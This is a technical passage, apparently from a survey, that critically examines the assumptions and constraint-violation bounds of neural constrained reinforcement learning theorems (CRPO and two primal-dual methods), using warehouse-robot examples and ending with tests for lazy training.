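These experiments measure reward and learning speed much more thoroughly than safety. Varga and colleagues say the agent meets the constraints after two or three episodes, but they do not tabulate how far its action probabilities were from the required values.

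In a test over 100 episodes of Cartpole with a learning rate of 0.001, the linear prediction of the change in the policy differed from the actual change by about 0.05%. But this agent had no constraints, so its updates contained none of the large artificial returns that can make the prediction less accurate. The test also averages the change over all states in an episode, which lets positive and negative errors cancel. It supports the formula for ordinary REINFORCE updates, but provides little evidence that the formula is accurate for the first few constrained updates.

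### Action probabilities and expected cost

A limit on expected cost does not imply a rule for actions at chosen points, nor does the rule imply the limit. Suppose the robot brakes at every blind corner with probability exactly 0.95, and collides half the time when it does not brake. Each corner then adds 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 expected collisions, so a robot that passes 10 corners per shift has 0.25 expected collisions, and one that passes 400 has 10. The number of corners it passes depends on its actions elsewhere, which the rule does not restrict. If the reward favours a route with many corners, training can raise the number of collisions while the robot obeys the rule at every corner. Conversely, a robot that avoids corners can satisfy a limit on collisions even if its probability of braking at them is low.

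The points also cover very little of the state space. All 18 constrained states in Cartpole have zero cart velocity and a pole angle of 0.25 or −0.25 radians. Varga and colleagues argue that a grid of points is enough because a smooth policy gives similar probabilities at nearby states. This is reasonable if the policy changes little between neighboring grid points, but they don't bound how quickly it can change. A grid with ten values per input has 10,000 points for Cartpole's four inputs and 100 million for Lunar Lander's eight, and the time to solve for the returns grows with the cube of the number of constraints.

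To cover whole regions, the revised version represents each region by a set of points and, in every episode, constrains the point that needs the largest correction. In a demonstration with four circular regions, the agent met the constraints by the ninth episode. One constraint made it push the cart left when the pole was leaning right and falling further right. Varga and colleagues chose the regions arbitrarily and note that the resulting policy is bad. The example shows that an agent can satisfy every constraint and still be unable to do the task safely or well.

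Constraints on action probabilities have two advantages over cost limits. An engineer can check them exactly at any state by running the network, without estimating anything from experience. They can also take effect before the agent has visited the dangerous state, whereas a cost critic usually has to be trained on collisions before it can predict them. These constraints are most useful when the dangerous states are few and the correct response is obvious, and they could supplement a cost limit in a CMDP.

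### Later uses of the kernel

The same three researchers next applied the idea to value learning. *Deep Q-learning* (Varga, Kulcsár and Haghir Chehreghani, 2022) uses artificial rewards to stabilize the training of a Q-network, without any safety constraint. The paper also explains why the kernel is harder to use in RL than in supervised learning. Even if the kernel function stays fixed, the algorithm evaluates it at a new pair of states at every step, so the kernel values that govern learning keep changing. Their controller treats this variation as a bounded uncertainty, which avoids recomputing the kernel each time. On three small control tasks, it performed about as well as double deep Q-learning.

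Andersson and colleagues applied the method to supervised learning by adjusting the training labels instead of the rewards. Because they compute the kernel only once, before training, their experiments show what happens when it drifts. On a house-price dataset, their method usually reached a lower error than gradient descent and tolerated higher learning rates. At the highest learning rate, however, the kernel of their network with one hidden layer changed quickly, and the network's predictions ended further from the true labels than they began. In other runs, the linear model failed its stability test but training converged anyway. Predictions based on the initial kernel can therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic about how a real network trains.

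*Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* says that earlier RL work used NTK theory only for proofs, which overlooks both papers by Varga and colleagues. It applies the kernel to exploration by calculating how an infinitely wide Q-network would learn and using an optimization solver to find states where the prediction error is large. Neither it nor the two follow-up papers test whether kernel-based corrections can keep an agent's expected cost within a limit.

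## What the theorems assume about costs, policies and environments

The guarantees for CRPO and the two 2026 primal-dual algorithms hold only under conditions on the cost, policy and environment. An engineer can check some of these conditions, but ordinary neural policies and common safety costs violate others.

| Condition | CRPO | 2026 theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Linearized critic represents the true values | exactly, at infinite width | up to ε_app |
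| Every weight change affects the policy | not required | required |
| Every policy keeps reaching every state | inputs must spread out instead | required |
| Some policy stays below the limit with room to spare | not required | required |
| Policy gradients fit the advantage | shared starting weights provide this | up to ε_bias |

### Costs that a linearized critic can represent

CRPO's neural theorem assumes that, for every policy the actor can express, the true Q-function of the reward and of each cost has the form

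Q(x) = f(x; θ₀) + E[ 1(w·x > 0) h(w)·x ].

Here x encodes a state and an action, f(x; θ₀) is the random starting network, and the average is over randomly drawn starting weights w. The indicator 1(w·x > 0) is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 otherwise. The function h gives each neuron's change in weights, and each entry of h is at most R/√d in absolute value, where d is the number of inputs. Xu and colleagues call this a mild condition because the class contains a general family of infinitely wide networks.

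Linear functions meet the condition if the starting network outputs zero. Giving pairs of neurons the same starting weights and opposite output signs ensures this. If the starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, half the neurons are active for any input, so a constant h yields the linear function h·x/2. Every policy has a linear Q-function if the expected cost and the probabilities of the next state are both linear in x. The assumption then holds for a large enough R.

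A collision cost can violate this assumption. Suppose the cost is 1 within 5 cm of a shelf and 0 elsewhere, and the robot moves deterministically. The true cost function then usually jumps at the boundary, but every function in the class is continuous. Moving the input by a small ε changes the average in the formula by at most about 1.3Rε. If one unit of input corresponds to 10 metres, a rise from 0 to 1 within a centimetre requires an R of about 760. The factor R^(5/2) in the critic bound of Cai, Yang and colleagues is then about 16 million.

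Random movement makes the problem easier. If the robot's stopping position varies with a standard deviation of 10 cm, its expected collision cost rises gradually, and the R required in this calculation is only about 30. CRPO's own Cartpole test lacks this randomness because the standard simulator moves the cart deterministically. Both costs in that test start at sharp thresholds, so the true cost functions probably lie outside the assumed class.

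The 2026 theorems assume only that the critic approximation error ε_app is finite, which is always true when costs are bounded and the mixing time is finite. A step-shaped cost is therefore allowed, but it increases the error term. In their bound on the policy's update direction, Satheesh and colleagues multiply ε_app by the square of the mixing time. With constants of 1, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 therefore contributes 0.07 to the reward bound for a robot with a mixing time of 7 steps, and about 3.5 for one with a mixing time of 347. Since the reward per step is at most 1, the bound is useless for the second robot.

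If taken literally, the critic's formula in both 2026 papers makes ε_app much larger still. It divides by √m after the last hidden layer and again at the output. With one hidden layer, this is the 1/m scaling that produces the mean-field limit rather than the NTK scaling. The network's gradient then has length of order 1/√m, so weights within a ball of radius R can change the output by only about R/√m. Both theorems let R grow as ln T and m grow in proportion to T. For T = 1 million, the output could change by about 0.014, times a constant. Such a critic can represent almost nothing, so ε_app is close to the mean square of the true Q-function. The extra factor is probably a misprint, since removing it restores the usual scaling.

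An engineer can estimate the approximation error for one policy by recording the costs that follow many state-action pairs, fitting them by linear regression on the network's gradients at initialization with the coefficients confined to the ball, and measuring the error on new data. This error also includes the randomness of the costs themselves, which repeated runs from the same state can help separate. But ε_app is the largest approximation error over all policies in the class, and no finite set of tests can establish that maximum.

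### Why sharp boundaries take long to learn

Even when a critic can approximate a sharp boundary, gradient descent may take a long time to find the approximation. With a fixed kernel and squared error, each component of the error shrinks as exp(−ηκt), where η is the step size, t is the number of updates and κ is the kernel's eigenvalue for that component. The kernels of ordinary networks have small eigenvalues for rapidly varying components, so the networks learn these components slowly, a tendency known as spectral bias.

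*Overcoming The Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* (Yang, Ajay and Agrawal, 2022) demonstrated the effect on a small decision problem. The state is a number between 0 and 1, the reward equals the state, and each of two actions moves the agent according to a random piecewise linear function with ten kinks. The optimal value function is jagged, and a four-layer network with 400 neurons per layer underfitted it after 400 passes over the data, even when trained directly on the correct values. Tripling the depth did not help, but the four-layer network fitted well after 2,000 passes. The optimal value function also varied more rapidly as the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.99, so long horizons make the critic's task harder.

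The bias is more severe when the eigenvalues fall faster. In *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features*, Li and Pathak (2021) say that the eigenvalues for ReLU networks fall roughly quadratically with frequency, which they call slow. They worry about the opposite problem, that ordinary networks fit too much rapid variation, including noise in the targets the critic computes from its own predictions. Yang and colleagues cite a lower bound that allows a much steeper fall when the network has many inputs.

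A step function takes many updates to fit even if the kernel's eigenvalues fall only quadratically with frequency. Its Fourier components shrink as 1/k with frequency k, so after fitting all frequencies up to K, the remaining squared error is proportional to 1/K. Halving the root-mean-square error therefore requires fitting frequencies four times as high, which takes 16 times as many updates. Fitting these frequencies also doubles the function's norm under the kernel, so R has to double. To keep the term R^(5/2)m^(−1/4) in the critic bound from growing, the network must then have 1,024 times as many neurons. Extra width does not remove the bias toward low frequencies, because the infinite-width kernel has it too.

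Changing the inputs can. Both papers feed the network sines and cosines of random combinations of the inputs, with a setting σ that controls how rapidly these vary. For a two-layer version, Li and Pathak calculate that the kernel between two inputs at distance r is

(2 − r²/2) exp(−σ²r²/2).

The kernel between two positions one metre apart (0.1 in the units above) is 99% of its maximum at σ = 1 and 1% at σ = 30. At σ = 30 the critic can learn a sharp boundary, but a collision in one place then has almost no effect on its estimate a metre away. The critic is also more likely to fit noise. When Li and Pathak added noise to the correct values of a small grid world, an ordinary network fitted the noise, while a suitably tuned version of their network fitted almost none of it.

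The theorems can apply when the inputs pass through a fixed encoding, such as fixed sines and cosines, provided the encoding meets each theorem's other conditions. They do not cover Li and Pathak's encoding, because it is trained.

### How many fixed features a cost may need

Fixed features also become a problem when the robot has many sensors. A polynomial of degree up to 4 in 30 sensor readings has 46,376 coefficients. A linear model with p features can represent only a p-dimensional space of functions, so it needs at least 46,376 features to represent all of these polynomials.

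To bound how much a linearized network misses, we can take 46,376 polynomials of degree at most 4 in the robot's 30 inputs, each with a mean square of 1, whose pairwise products average zero over those inputs. A model with p features can explain shares of their mean squares that add up to at most p, so on average it leaves at least 1 − p/46,376 unexplained, however large the ball. A linearized network with 1,000 neurons in one hidden layer has 30,000 features, so it leaves at least 35% unexplained. With 10,000 neurons, it has 300,000 features, which could be enough for degree 4. Polynomials of degree 6, however, have 1,947,792 coefficients, and the same network leaves at least 84% unexplained on average.

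Real costs are not typical members of this set. The chance of a collision may depend on only four of the 30 readings, and a degree-4 polynomial in four variables has just 70 coefficients. A network that learns features can in principle learn which four readings matter, but a linearized network is limited to the features it had at initialization, most of which mix in the 26 irrelevant readings. Fixed features could still work well if the engineer already knows the relevant readings and supplies only those.

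### Policies whose every weight matters

The 2026 theorems assume that some number μ_F > 0 satisfies

uᵀF(θ)u ≥ μ_F

for every unit vector u and every setting θ of the policy's weights, where F is the Fisher information matrix. In other words, every small change of weights must change the policy at a minimum rate. Satheesh and colleagues defend the assumption as standard in analyses of policy gradients, and note that it makes the natural gradient direction well defined.

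Common neural policies break it. A softmax policy turns one score per action into probabilities, and adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Let u be the direction that raises all the output biases equally. The slope of ln π(a|s) along u is then zero for every state and action. Since

uᵀFu = E[ (∇ln π(a|s)·u)² ] = 0,

F has a zero eigenvalue, and no positive μ_F exists.

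ReLU layers add more zero eigenvalues. Multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Each neuron generally adds one such direction, so a ReLU policy with two hidden layers of 128 neurons has 256. Adding the same vector to the output weights of every action also changes all scores equally, which gives another 128 directions. Together with the bias direction, these make at least 385 eigenvalues zero.

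Removing these redundancies would not be enough, because the theorems also assume that ∇ln π has length at most some constant G. The eigenvalues of F add up to the average squared length of ∇ln π, which is at most G², so for a policy with n weights the smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed G²/n. With four inputs and two actions, the network above has 17,410 weights, so μ_F would be at most G²/17,410.

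Naskar and Aggarwal give an example that meets the condition, a table with a separate score for each action in each state, with one score per state held fixed. The probabilities of all states and actions must also stay above a positive floor. With 10,000 equally common states, two actions and a 1% floor on action probabilities, μ_F is about one millionth.

The floor conflicts with optimizing the policy. With a single constraint, the best policy typically takes one action with certainty in nearly every state. Each natural gradient step in this table raises an action's score by the step size times its advantage. If braking's advantage stays 1 unit above turning's and the step size is 0.01, 1,000 updates multiply the odds of braking relative to turning by e¹⁰, about 22,000. Neither algorithm has a step that enforces a floor, so as the policy approaches such an optimum, F approaches a matrix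 with zero eigenvalues.

For continuous actions, a Gaussian policy with fixed variance and a mean that is linear in independent features satisfies the Fisher condition but breaks the assumption of a bounded gradient. Its ∇ln π is proportional to the distance between the action and the mean, which has no upper limit. Satheesh and colleagues nevertheless list Gaussian policies among those that satisfy the assumption. Limiting both the actions and the means to a fixed range would make their claim true.

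A pseudoinverse, which ignores the zero eigenvalues, solves part of the problem. Naskar and Aggarwal use one in their update but still assume a positive μ_F, and their bound on the length of the update contains 1/μ_F. They could drop this assumption for exact redundancies such as the shared bias. The policy gradient is an average of terms proportional to ∇ln π, so it has no component along a redundant direction. Gradient descent on the quadratic objective, started from zero, also never moves in such a direction, so a proof could use the smallest nonzero eigenvalue instead. The proof would still need a positive lower bound on that eigenvalue, and no such bound holds as the policy becomes deterministic.

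Damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to F, provides a lower bound but changes the update. With damping of 0.01, a component whose eigenvalue is 0.01 moves half as far as it would without damping, and one whose eigenvalue is 0.0001 moves about 1% as far. The proofs leave the bias of the update unscaled, so a damped version would need an extra error term that more training does not remove. CRPO avoids the issue by restricting the update to a ball, where a best fit always exists. The accuracy of that fit depends on the shared starting weights and on CRPO's stronger assumption about the critic.

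### Environments without permanent failure

Both 2026 theorems assume ergodicity under every stationary policy, meaning that the robot can reach every state from any other and its visits don't follow a fixed cycle. A robot that crosses between the two halves of a warehouse with probability 0.05, whatever it does, meets this condition. A robot that can stand still violates it, because under the policy of always waiting it never leaves its starting state.

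In the proofs, the condition gives each policy a single long-run distribution and ensures that the data correct the critic's errors at a positive rate. That rate would be zero if the two halves of the warehouse were disconnected. Satheesh and colleagues' lemma allows a different rate for each policy, but their convergence theorem uses the same rate for all of them. As an action becomes rare in some state, the critic gets less data about it and the rate falls towards zero, so the theorem needs a lower bound on action probabilities here too.

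Satheesh and colleagues also say that ergodicity makes the largest mixing time finite. This is true with finitely many states, but they claim to cover infinite state spaces too. Suppose the state is the number of waiting orders and the robot can complete at most one per step. If 1 million orders are waiting, the queue takes about a million steps to get near its usual length. Since the queue can start at any length, no finite mixing time covers every starting state. Naskar and Aggarwal avoid this problem by assuming finitely many states and actions.

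CRPO instead assumes that the probability of an input lying within distance τ of any plane through the origin is at most a constant times τ. Xu and colleagues say that most ergodic environments can satisfy this, but no environment with finitely many state-action pairs does. In such an environment, at least one input has positive probability, so a plane through the origin that contains it has positive probability even at τ = 0, where the bound is zero. CRPO's neural theorem and Naskar and Aggarwal's theorem therefore cover no environments in common.

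Ergodicity matters for safety mainly because it excludes irreversible failure. If the robot can fall off a loading dock and never work again, it cannot leave the fallen state. If every policy carries some risk of a fall, every policy has the same long-run average, that of the fallen state. CRPO measures discounted costs, but it trains its critics on states drawn from the long-run distribution, which would contain only the fallen state.

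A modeller can restore ergodicity by replacing a fallen robot after, say, 1,000 steps that each cost 1. If a robot falls once every 100,000 steps, including the replacement time, its average cost is 0.01, the same as for a robot that bumps a shelf once every 100 steps at a cost of 1 per bump. Treating the two as equal may be reasonable for damaged equipment, but an injured person has no equivalent replacement. An average over infinitely many steps also gives no weight to a single harmful event, whatever its cost, unless the costs continue afterwards.

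Ergodicity also means that no policy can entirely avoid an unsafe state that the model includes. Naskar and Aggarwal note that in a finite ergodic environment, every policy visits every state with a positive long-run frequency. If the model includes a "robot in collision" state, the robot will keep colliding under every policy, and a constraint can only limit how often it does. An engineer who needs that frequency to be zero has to make collisions physically impossible, for example with a barrier, and remove the state from the model.

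### Room below the limit

The Slater condition requires some policy to have an expected cost at least δ below the limit, where δ is positive. No policy can meet this condition if the rule is that a cost must never occur, because the limit is then zero and an expected cost cannot be negative. The condition also fails if the limit equals the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve.

This condition is the easiest to test, because one cautious policy is enough. Suppose a crawling robot has 20 collisions in 10,000 steps and the limit is 0.01 per step. Its estimated collision rate is 0.002, with a standard error of about 0.00045 if the collisions are independent. Allowing two standard errors, the rate is at most about 0.0029, so the engineer can set the margin δ to 0.007. The condition still holds if δ underestimates the true margin, because a policy that is 0.008 below the limit is also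 at least 0.007 below it. However, a smaller δ raises the maximum penalty, 2/δ, which loosens other parts of the bound.

The test requires a lot of data when the harm is rare. If the limit is one accident per million steps and the engineer wants a margin of half that limit, the cautious policy has to complete about 6 million independent steps without an accident to establish that margin with 95% confidence.

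### Gradients that fit where the optimal policy goes

The policy compatibility error ε_bias is defined using the combined advantage, which is the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage, where λ is the penalty per collision. For a given policy π, w is the vector for which ∇ln π·w best fits this advantage on the states and actions π visits. The theorems require ε_bias to bound the mean squared error of the same w on the states and actions an optimal policy visits. This bound must hold for every policy in the class and every λ between 0 and 2/δ.

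Naskar and Aggarwal's table of action scores has an ε_bias of zero, because it can adjust each action in each state separately. A policy that shares weights between states may not be able to do this. Suppose one weight sets the probability of braking everywhere, currently 0.5. In the aisle, braking has an advantage of −1 and driving on has +1, while at a blind corner the signs are reversed. If the robot spends 90% of its time in the aisle, the best fit gives braking an advantage of −0.8 in both places. The squared error is 0.04 in the aisle and 3.24 at the corner. If an optimal policy spends half its time at corners, the mean squared error over the states it visits is 1.64. The square root of this, which enters the bound, is about 1.3, more than the largest possible reward per step.

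A large penalty multiplier λ can magnify even a small error in fitting the cost advantage. With a Slater margin of 0.008, λ can reach 250. If the policy's gradients fit the cost advantage with a root-mean-square error of 0.01 on an optimal policy's states, that error can contribute up to 2.5 to √ε_bias. A tight safety margin therefore makes it harder to keep ε_bias small.

An engineer cannot measure ε_bias directly without knowing an optimal policy. The error on the current policy's own states is easy to estimate but can be misleadingly low, as in the corner example, where it is only 0.36. A better check would collect states with the best safe policy found so far, estimate the advantages there from repeated simulations, and test the fit on them. This would still cover only the policies and penalties tested. One could compute the error for many policies in a problem small enough to solve exactly,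 but neural networks are rarely needed for such problems.

To support a negligible ε_bias, Satheesh and colleagues cite results about very wide networks. But μ_F is at most G²/n, where n is the number of weights, so making the policy wide enough for a negligible ε_bias pushes μ_F towards zero. The theorems' hidden constants grow as μ_F shrinks.

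## What the violation bounds measure, and their size at practical widths

If a robot, its costs and its warehouse meet every condition of one of these theorems, the theorem bounds the average constraint violation over several policies. Some of these averages can stay within the bound even when individual policies are very unsafe. At the network widths engineers use, the bound can also exceed the largest possible cost.

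### CRPO's randomly drawn policy

CRPO's Theorem 2 bounds the expected cost of a policy drawn at random from N₀, the set of policies whose estimated costs were all no more than η above their limits. The expectation is over this draw only, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ over the randomness in training.

Because each member of N₀ passed the check separately, low costs in some members cannot offset a large violation in another. Xu and colleagues state only the bound on the average, and their proof of it has a gap. They claim that either the average violation is at most zero or N₀ contains at least half of all T policies. But when N₀ contains fewer than half, their lemma shows only that its members' average reward is at least the optimal reward, which does not limit their costs. This gap is easy to fix, because their critic bound holds in every iteration and therefore limits the violation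 of each member, however small N₀ is.

The check also depends on the critic's accuracy in the states where the robot starts. CRPO averages the cost critic's predictions over those states, but TD learning makes the critic accurate in the states the robot visits in the long run. If the robot starts each shift at a charging point it otherwise rarely visits, the estimate can be badly wrong even though the critic's average error is small. The proof uses a density-ratio constant to convert the critic's average error into the error over starting states. Xu and colleagues define that constant only for the states an optimal policy visits, so the theorem needs a further assumption about starting states.

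The bound doesn't cover policies outside N₀, but the proof implies a limit on their average cost if the Slater condition also holds. Consider an example with a single limit of 5 collisions, an optimal penalty of 10 units of reward per collision, and the earlier values T = 10,000, B = 0.2 and η = 0.4. If N₀ has 5,000 members that each exceed the limit by at most 0.4, each earns at most 4 more units of reward than the optimal policy. The other 5,000 policies can then exceed the optimal policy's cost by at most (2,000 + 5,000 × 4)/5,000 = 4.4 collisions on average. With γ = 0.99, about 200 of them could still have the maximum cost of 100.

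### Averages in which violations cancel

The two primal-dual theorems bound the signed average

(1/K) Σ_k E[J_c(θ_k) − d]

over all K policies from training. A policy below the limit offsets one above it. Satheesh and colleagues and Naskar and Aggarwal set the limit to zero and let the cost per step range from −1 to 1. Policies that alternate between −0.5 and +0.5 then have an average violation of zero, although half of them break the constraint by a wide margin.

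The table shows the same effect for a robot with a limit of 0.01 collisions per step. The third column gives the average of max(0, J_c − d), which counts only the amounts by which J_c exceeds d.

| Collisions per step under the K policies | Signed average violation | Average excess | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| alternately 0 and 0.02 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0 for 99% of policies, 1 for the rest | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

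Violations can also cancel between training runs, because the bound contains an expectation over the data. Suppose half of all runs produce only policies with 0.02 collisions per step, and the other half produce only policies with none. The signed average violation is again zero, but an engineer who trains once has an even chance of getting a robot that always exceeds the limit. Naskar and Aggarwal's theorem holds with high probability over the critics' starting weights, but it averages over all the randomness after that.

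The signed average is the expected violation of a policy the engineer picks at random from the K policies. In a finite ergodic warehouse, a single policy can have the same average reward and cost as the K policies. In each state, it mixes their actions, weighting each policy by how often it visits that state. Neither algorithm computes this policy, and averaging the networks' weights does not produce it.

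### The last policy, a single run and the training period

These averages give little assurance to an engineer who deploys the last policy. With K = 10,000, a final policy that collides at every step raises the signed average by only about 0.0001. In CRPO, the last policy may not belong to N₀.

A bound on expected cost also implies little about the cost of a single episode. By Markov's inequality, a robot with at most 5 expected discounted collisions per episode has at most a 10% chance of reaching 50. A tighter bound requires information about how costs vary. The problem is smaller for average costs, because in a finite ergodic environment, the average cost over one long run under a fixed policy approaches the expected cost per step.

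The primal-dual average comes closer to measuring harm during training, since the robot runs every policy in it, but it doesn't count collisions. The robot begins each round wherever the last one ended, so its actual costs can differ from the new policy's long-run average until the Markov chain has mixed. Later policies that are cautious enough can also offset a thousand early collisions in the average without undoing the damage.

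### Stronger kinds of guarantee

A positive-part bound limits the average excess in the third column of the table, so cautious policies can't offset dangerous ones. It still allows rare failures, such as about one policy in 10,000 colliding at every step when the bound is 0.0001. A last-iterate bound applies to the final policy, so the engineer need not store the earlier ones, but it doesn't restrict them. A zero-violation bound sets the permitted excess to zero, but if it applies to a signed average, individual policies can still exceed the limit.

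CRPO limits the excess of each member of N₀, so it already gives a positive-part bound within that set. The primal-dual theorems give neither a positive-part bound nor a last-iterate bound. Gaur and colleagues proved a last-iterate result with a neural critic, but for unconstrained problems.

To avoid any violation, *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal, 2022) trains against a stricter limit. In the earlier example, the limit is 5 collisions. The best policy earns 60 with 5 collisions, and crawling earns 20 with 1. If the engineer lowers the limit to 4, choosing the best policy with probability 3/4 and crawling with probability 1/4 meets it exactly and earns 50, so the stricter limit reduces the reward by at most 10. The engineer can lower the limit by at most 4, because the example has no policy with fewer than 1 collision.

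Their method allows general policies, including deep networks, but has no neural critic. It estimates each value by starting the robot in a given state and adding up its costs over a run that continues with probability γ after each step. Step t is therefore included with probability γ^t, so the undiscounted sum equals the discounted value on average. At γ = 0.99, runs average about 100 steps. This approach avoids the projection ball and the width condition, but it requires many fresh runs from chosen states.

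Naskar and Aggarwal list two earlier average-reward methods as having zero violation, one that learns a model of the environment and one for linear problems. Satheesh and colleagues instead list the linear method's violation as order T^(−1/2). Neither method has a neural critic.

An engineer could also tighten the limit in the neural algorithms, which gives zero average violation if the tightening is larger than the theorem's bound. With a Slater margin of 0.008, the tightening, √ε_app and √ε_bias must all be below 0.008. The mean squared errors ε_app and ε_bias must then each be below 0.000064, even with constants of 1. Using half the margin for tightening also doubles the cap on the penalty, from 250 to 500 units of reward per collision.

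### CRPO's bound in numbers

To compare the bounds with real networks, we can set the unknown constants to 1 and ignore logarithms. CRPO's width term is then

1/((1 − γ)^2.5 m^(1/8)).

At γ = 0.99 and m = 128, the width of each hidden layer in Xu and colleagues' experiments, this is about 54,500, but the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100 when the cost per step is at most 1.

| γ | Largest possible cost | Width term at m = 128 | Width at which the term equals the largest cost | Width at which the term equals 1 |
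|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.1 | 4,096 | about 1 million |
| 0.9 | 10 | 172 | 10¹² | 10²⁰ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 54,500 | 10²⁴ | 10⁴⁰ |

More training barely lowers the stated bound. Its other term is 100/√T at γ = 0.99, so at width 128 the total falls from about 54,600 after one iteration to about 54,500 after infinitely many. The published tolerance also contains the term m/((1 − γ)√T), which with 10⁴⁰ neurons takes 10⁸⁴ iterations to fall to 1.

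Small hidden constants are unlikely to rescue the bound. The appendix gives an explicit constant for a part of the width error that shrinks faster, as m^(−1/4). At γ = 0.99, this part is at least

1,600 R^1.5/(√d₁ m^(1/4)),

where R is the radius of the projection ball and d₁ is the smallest length that a neuron's starting weight vector can have. The formula also contains two other constants, but the theorem's own assumptions force both to be at least 1. With R = d₁ = 1 and m = 128, the result is about 476, which is already above 100. With the R of nearly 100 that costs near 100 require, it is about 476,000.

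This part appears in the tolerance η as well as in the final bound. Following the theorem's settings at width 128 would therefore give CRPO a tolerance of at least 476 collisions. Every policy would pass the check, so CRPO would take only reward steps. The theorem would still hold, even though the agent would ignore its constraint. The experiments avoided this by using a tolerance of 0.5.

### The primal-dual bounds in numbers

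The first primal-dual bound is much smaller. At width 256, its m^(−1/4) term is 0.25, which is below the largest possible violation of 1 per step. But for a robot limited to 0.01 collisions per step, a violation of 0.25 would allow up to 0.26 collisions per step, which is 26 times the limit. Reducing the term to 0.01 requires a width of 10⁸.

The stated bound also omits its dependence on the mixing time. In their analysis of the policy update, Satheesh and colleagues bound the mean squared error by a sum that includes the cube of the mixing time divided by √T, and the convergence proof multiplies this sum by a step size of order T^(−1/4). At T = 100 million, the mixing-time term multiplied by the step size is about 0.0003 for the robot with a mixing time of 7 steps and about 42 for the robot with a mixing time of 347.

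The July bound of Naskar and Aggarwal falls as T^(−1/2), with a critic width proportional to T. A budget of T = 10⁶ suggests a width of a million, so each matrix between two hidden layers has 10¹² weights, compared with 65,536 for layers of 256 neurons. At four bytes per weight, one such matrix fills 4 terabytes, and the algorithm needs several copies of each critic. Training a critic takes 15 billion steps, and evaluating one such matrix once per step takes 1.5 × 10²² multiplications in total. The paper's estimate of the resources required counts only steps in the environment and leaves out computation and memory.

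For a looser bound of 0.01, a budget and a width of 10,000 each are enough. Each matrix then has 100 million weights, which fits on ordinary hardware.

The theorem does not cover a width of m = 256 with a budget of a million, but the intermediate bounds in its proof contain the width separately, so we can estimate the errors at that width. The critic's bias is of order √(τ/m), where τ is the mixing time, which gives about 0.17 for τ = 7 and 1.2 for τ = 347. These figures ignore logarithms. If we include the factor ln(H_max/ε), where H_max is the longest critic run and ε = 0.05 sets the confidence level, 0.17 becomes 0.68. The next step of the proof multiplies the squared bias by the same factor again, which contributes about 2.8 to the policy update's error. At this width, the proof therefore gives no information about the violation, even for a robot that mixes quickly.

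### What a vacuous bound can support

A bound is vacuous if it exceeds the maximum possible value of the quantity it bounds. CRPO's bound at width 128 and γ = 0.99 holds even for a policy with random weights, or one that crashes at every opportunity, because neither can have a cost above 100. The bound is therefore no evidence that a particular agent of this size is safe.

Theorists intend these formulas as upper bounds, not predictions. The bounds must hold for the worst problem that satisfies the assumptions, and each inequality in a proof can add slack, so a vacuous bound is no reason to expect failure. In the CRPO experiments, costs stayed close to their limits with 128 neurons per layer. Xu and colleagues also tried tolerances η from 0.5 to 10 on Acrobot and report almost identical learning curves, although a tolerance of 10 lets policies into N₀ with cost estimates up to 9.5 higher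 than a tolerance of 0.5 does. The agent's actual costs evidently depended much less on η than the bound does.

The bounds are pessimistic partly because they cover every problem. Bai and colleagues cite a lower bound of order 1/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) on the number of samples needed for zero violation, where ε is the permitted loss of reward. If the constant is 1, that is 10¹⁰ samples at γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. Some problems are therefore hard for every algorithm, but a particular warehouse task may be far easier.

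The rest may come from the proofs. CRPO's width error involves repeated square roots and ReLU neurons that switch abruptly. If a proof for smooth activations could replace m^(−1/8) with m^(−1/2) and leave the other factors unchanged, the width needed at γ = 0.99 would fall from 10⁴⁰ to 10¹⁰. A width of 10¹⁰ is still far beyond practice, but the drop shows how strongly these numbers depend on the method of proof. Under the assumptions, the violation tends to zero as width and training grow together at suitable rates, and this result depends less on the method of proof. It rules out a built-in flaw that would keep the algorithm unsafe however large the network and however long the training.

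### Which comparisons survive

The table gives the training budget and width at which each term reaches 1% of the largest possible cost or violation, assuming γ = 0.99 for CRPO and no residual errors.

| Theorem | Target | T | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, as stated | 1 discounted collision | 10⁴ | 10⁴⁰ |
| Satheesh and colleagues | 0.01 per step | 10⁸ | 10⁸ |
| Naskar and Aggarwal | 0.01 per step | 10⁴ | 10⁴ |

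Comparing the two primal-dual theorems is reasonable because they address nearly the same problem with similar algorithms, and the improvement clearly comes from long critic runs that take less computation. But the comparison concerns what could be proved for large T. If the faster-shrinking bound had a constant 100 times larger, it would be smaller only for T above 10⁸. Neither bound shows which algorithm would cause fewer collisions at width 256.

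The gap between CRPO and the other two arises mostly because CRPO's formula shows its dependence on the horizon explicitly, which contributes a factor of 100,000, whereas the primal-dual bounds include the mixing time in their constants. Without the horizon factor, CRPO's width term would reach 0.01 at m = 10¹⁶. The theorems also bound different quantities, since CRPO's average covers only policies that passed a check. A smaller signed average can therefore come with worse individual policies.

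Bai and colleagues state that CRPO needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples to bring both errors down to ε, ignoring the horizon. They set m = T⁴, which makes the width term shrink as 1/√T. But the published tolerance also contains m/√T, which then grows as T^3.5, so the permitted violation increases with training. If m is instead chosen to balance the two parts of the tolerance, CRPO needs on the order of 1/ε²² samples, which for ε = 0.1 is 10²² rather than a million. The 1/ε⁶ count would be right if a better proof removed the factor m from the tolerance.

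## Whether deep reinforcement learning agents stay near initialization

A network that is far too narrow for the proofs to give a useful bound can still train roughly as they describe if its weights stay near their starting values. An engineer can check whether they do by comparing the trained weights with a saved copy of the initial ones.

### Three tests of lazy training

Suppose the engineer has trained the warehouse robot's cost critic and wants to know whether the training was lazy. There are three common tests.

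1. Measure how far each weight matrix W has moved from its starting value W₀, as the ratio ‖W − W₀‖/‖W₀‖. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
2. Choose a fixed set of states and actions, compute the matrix K of kernel values between them before and after training, and take the ratio ‖K − K₀‖/‖K₀‖.
3. Compare the trained network with the linearized network.

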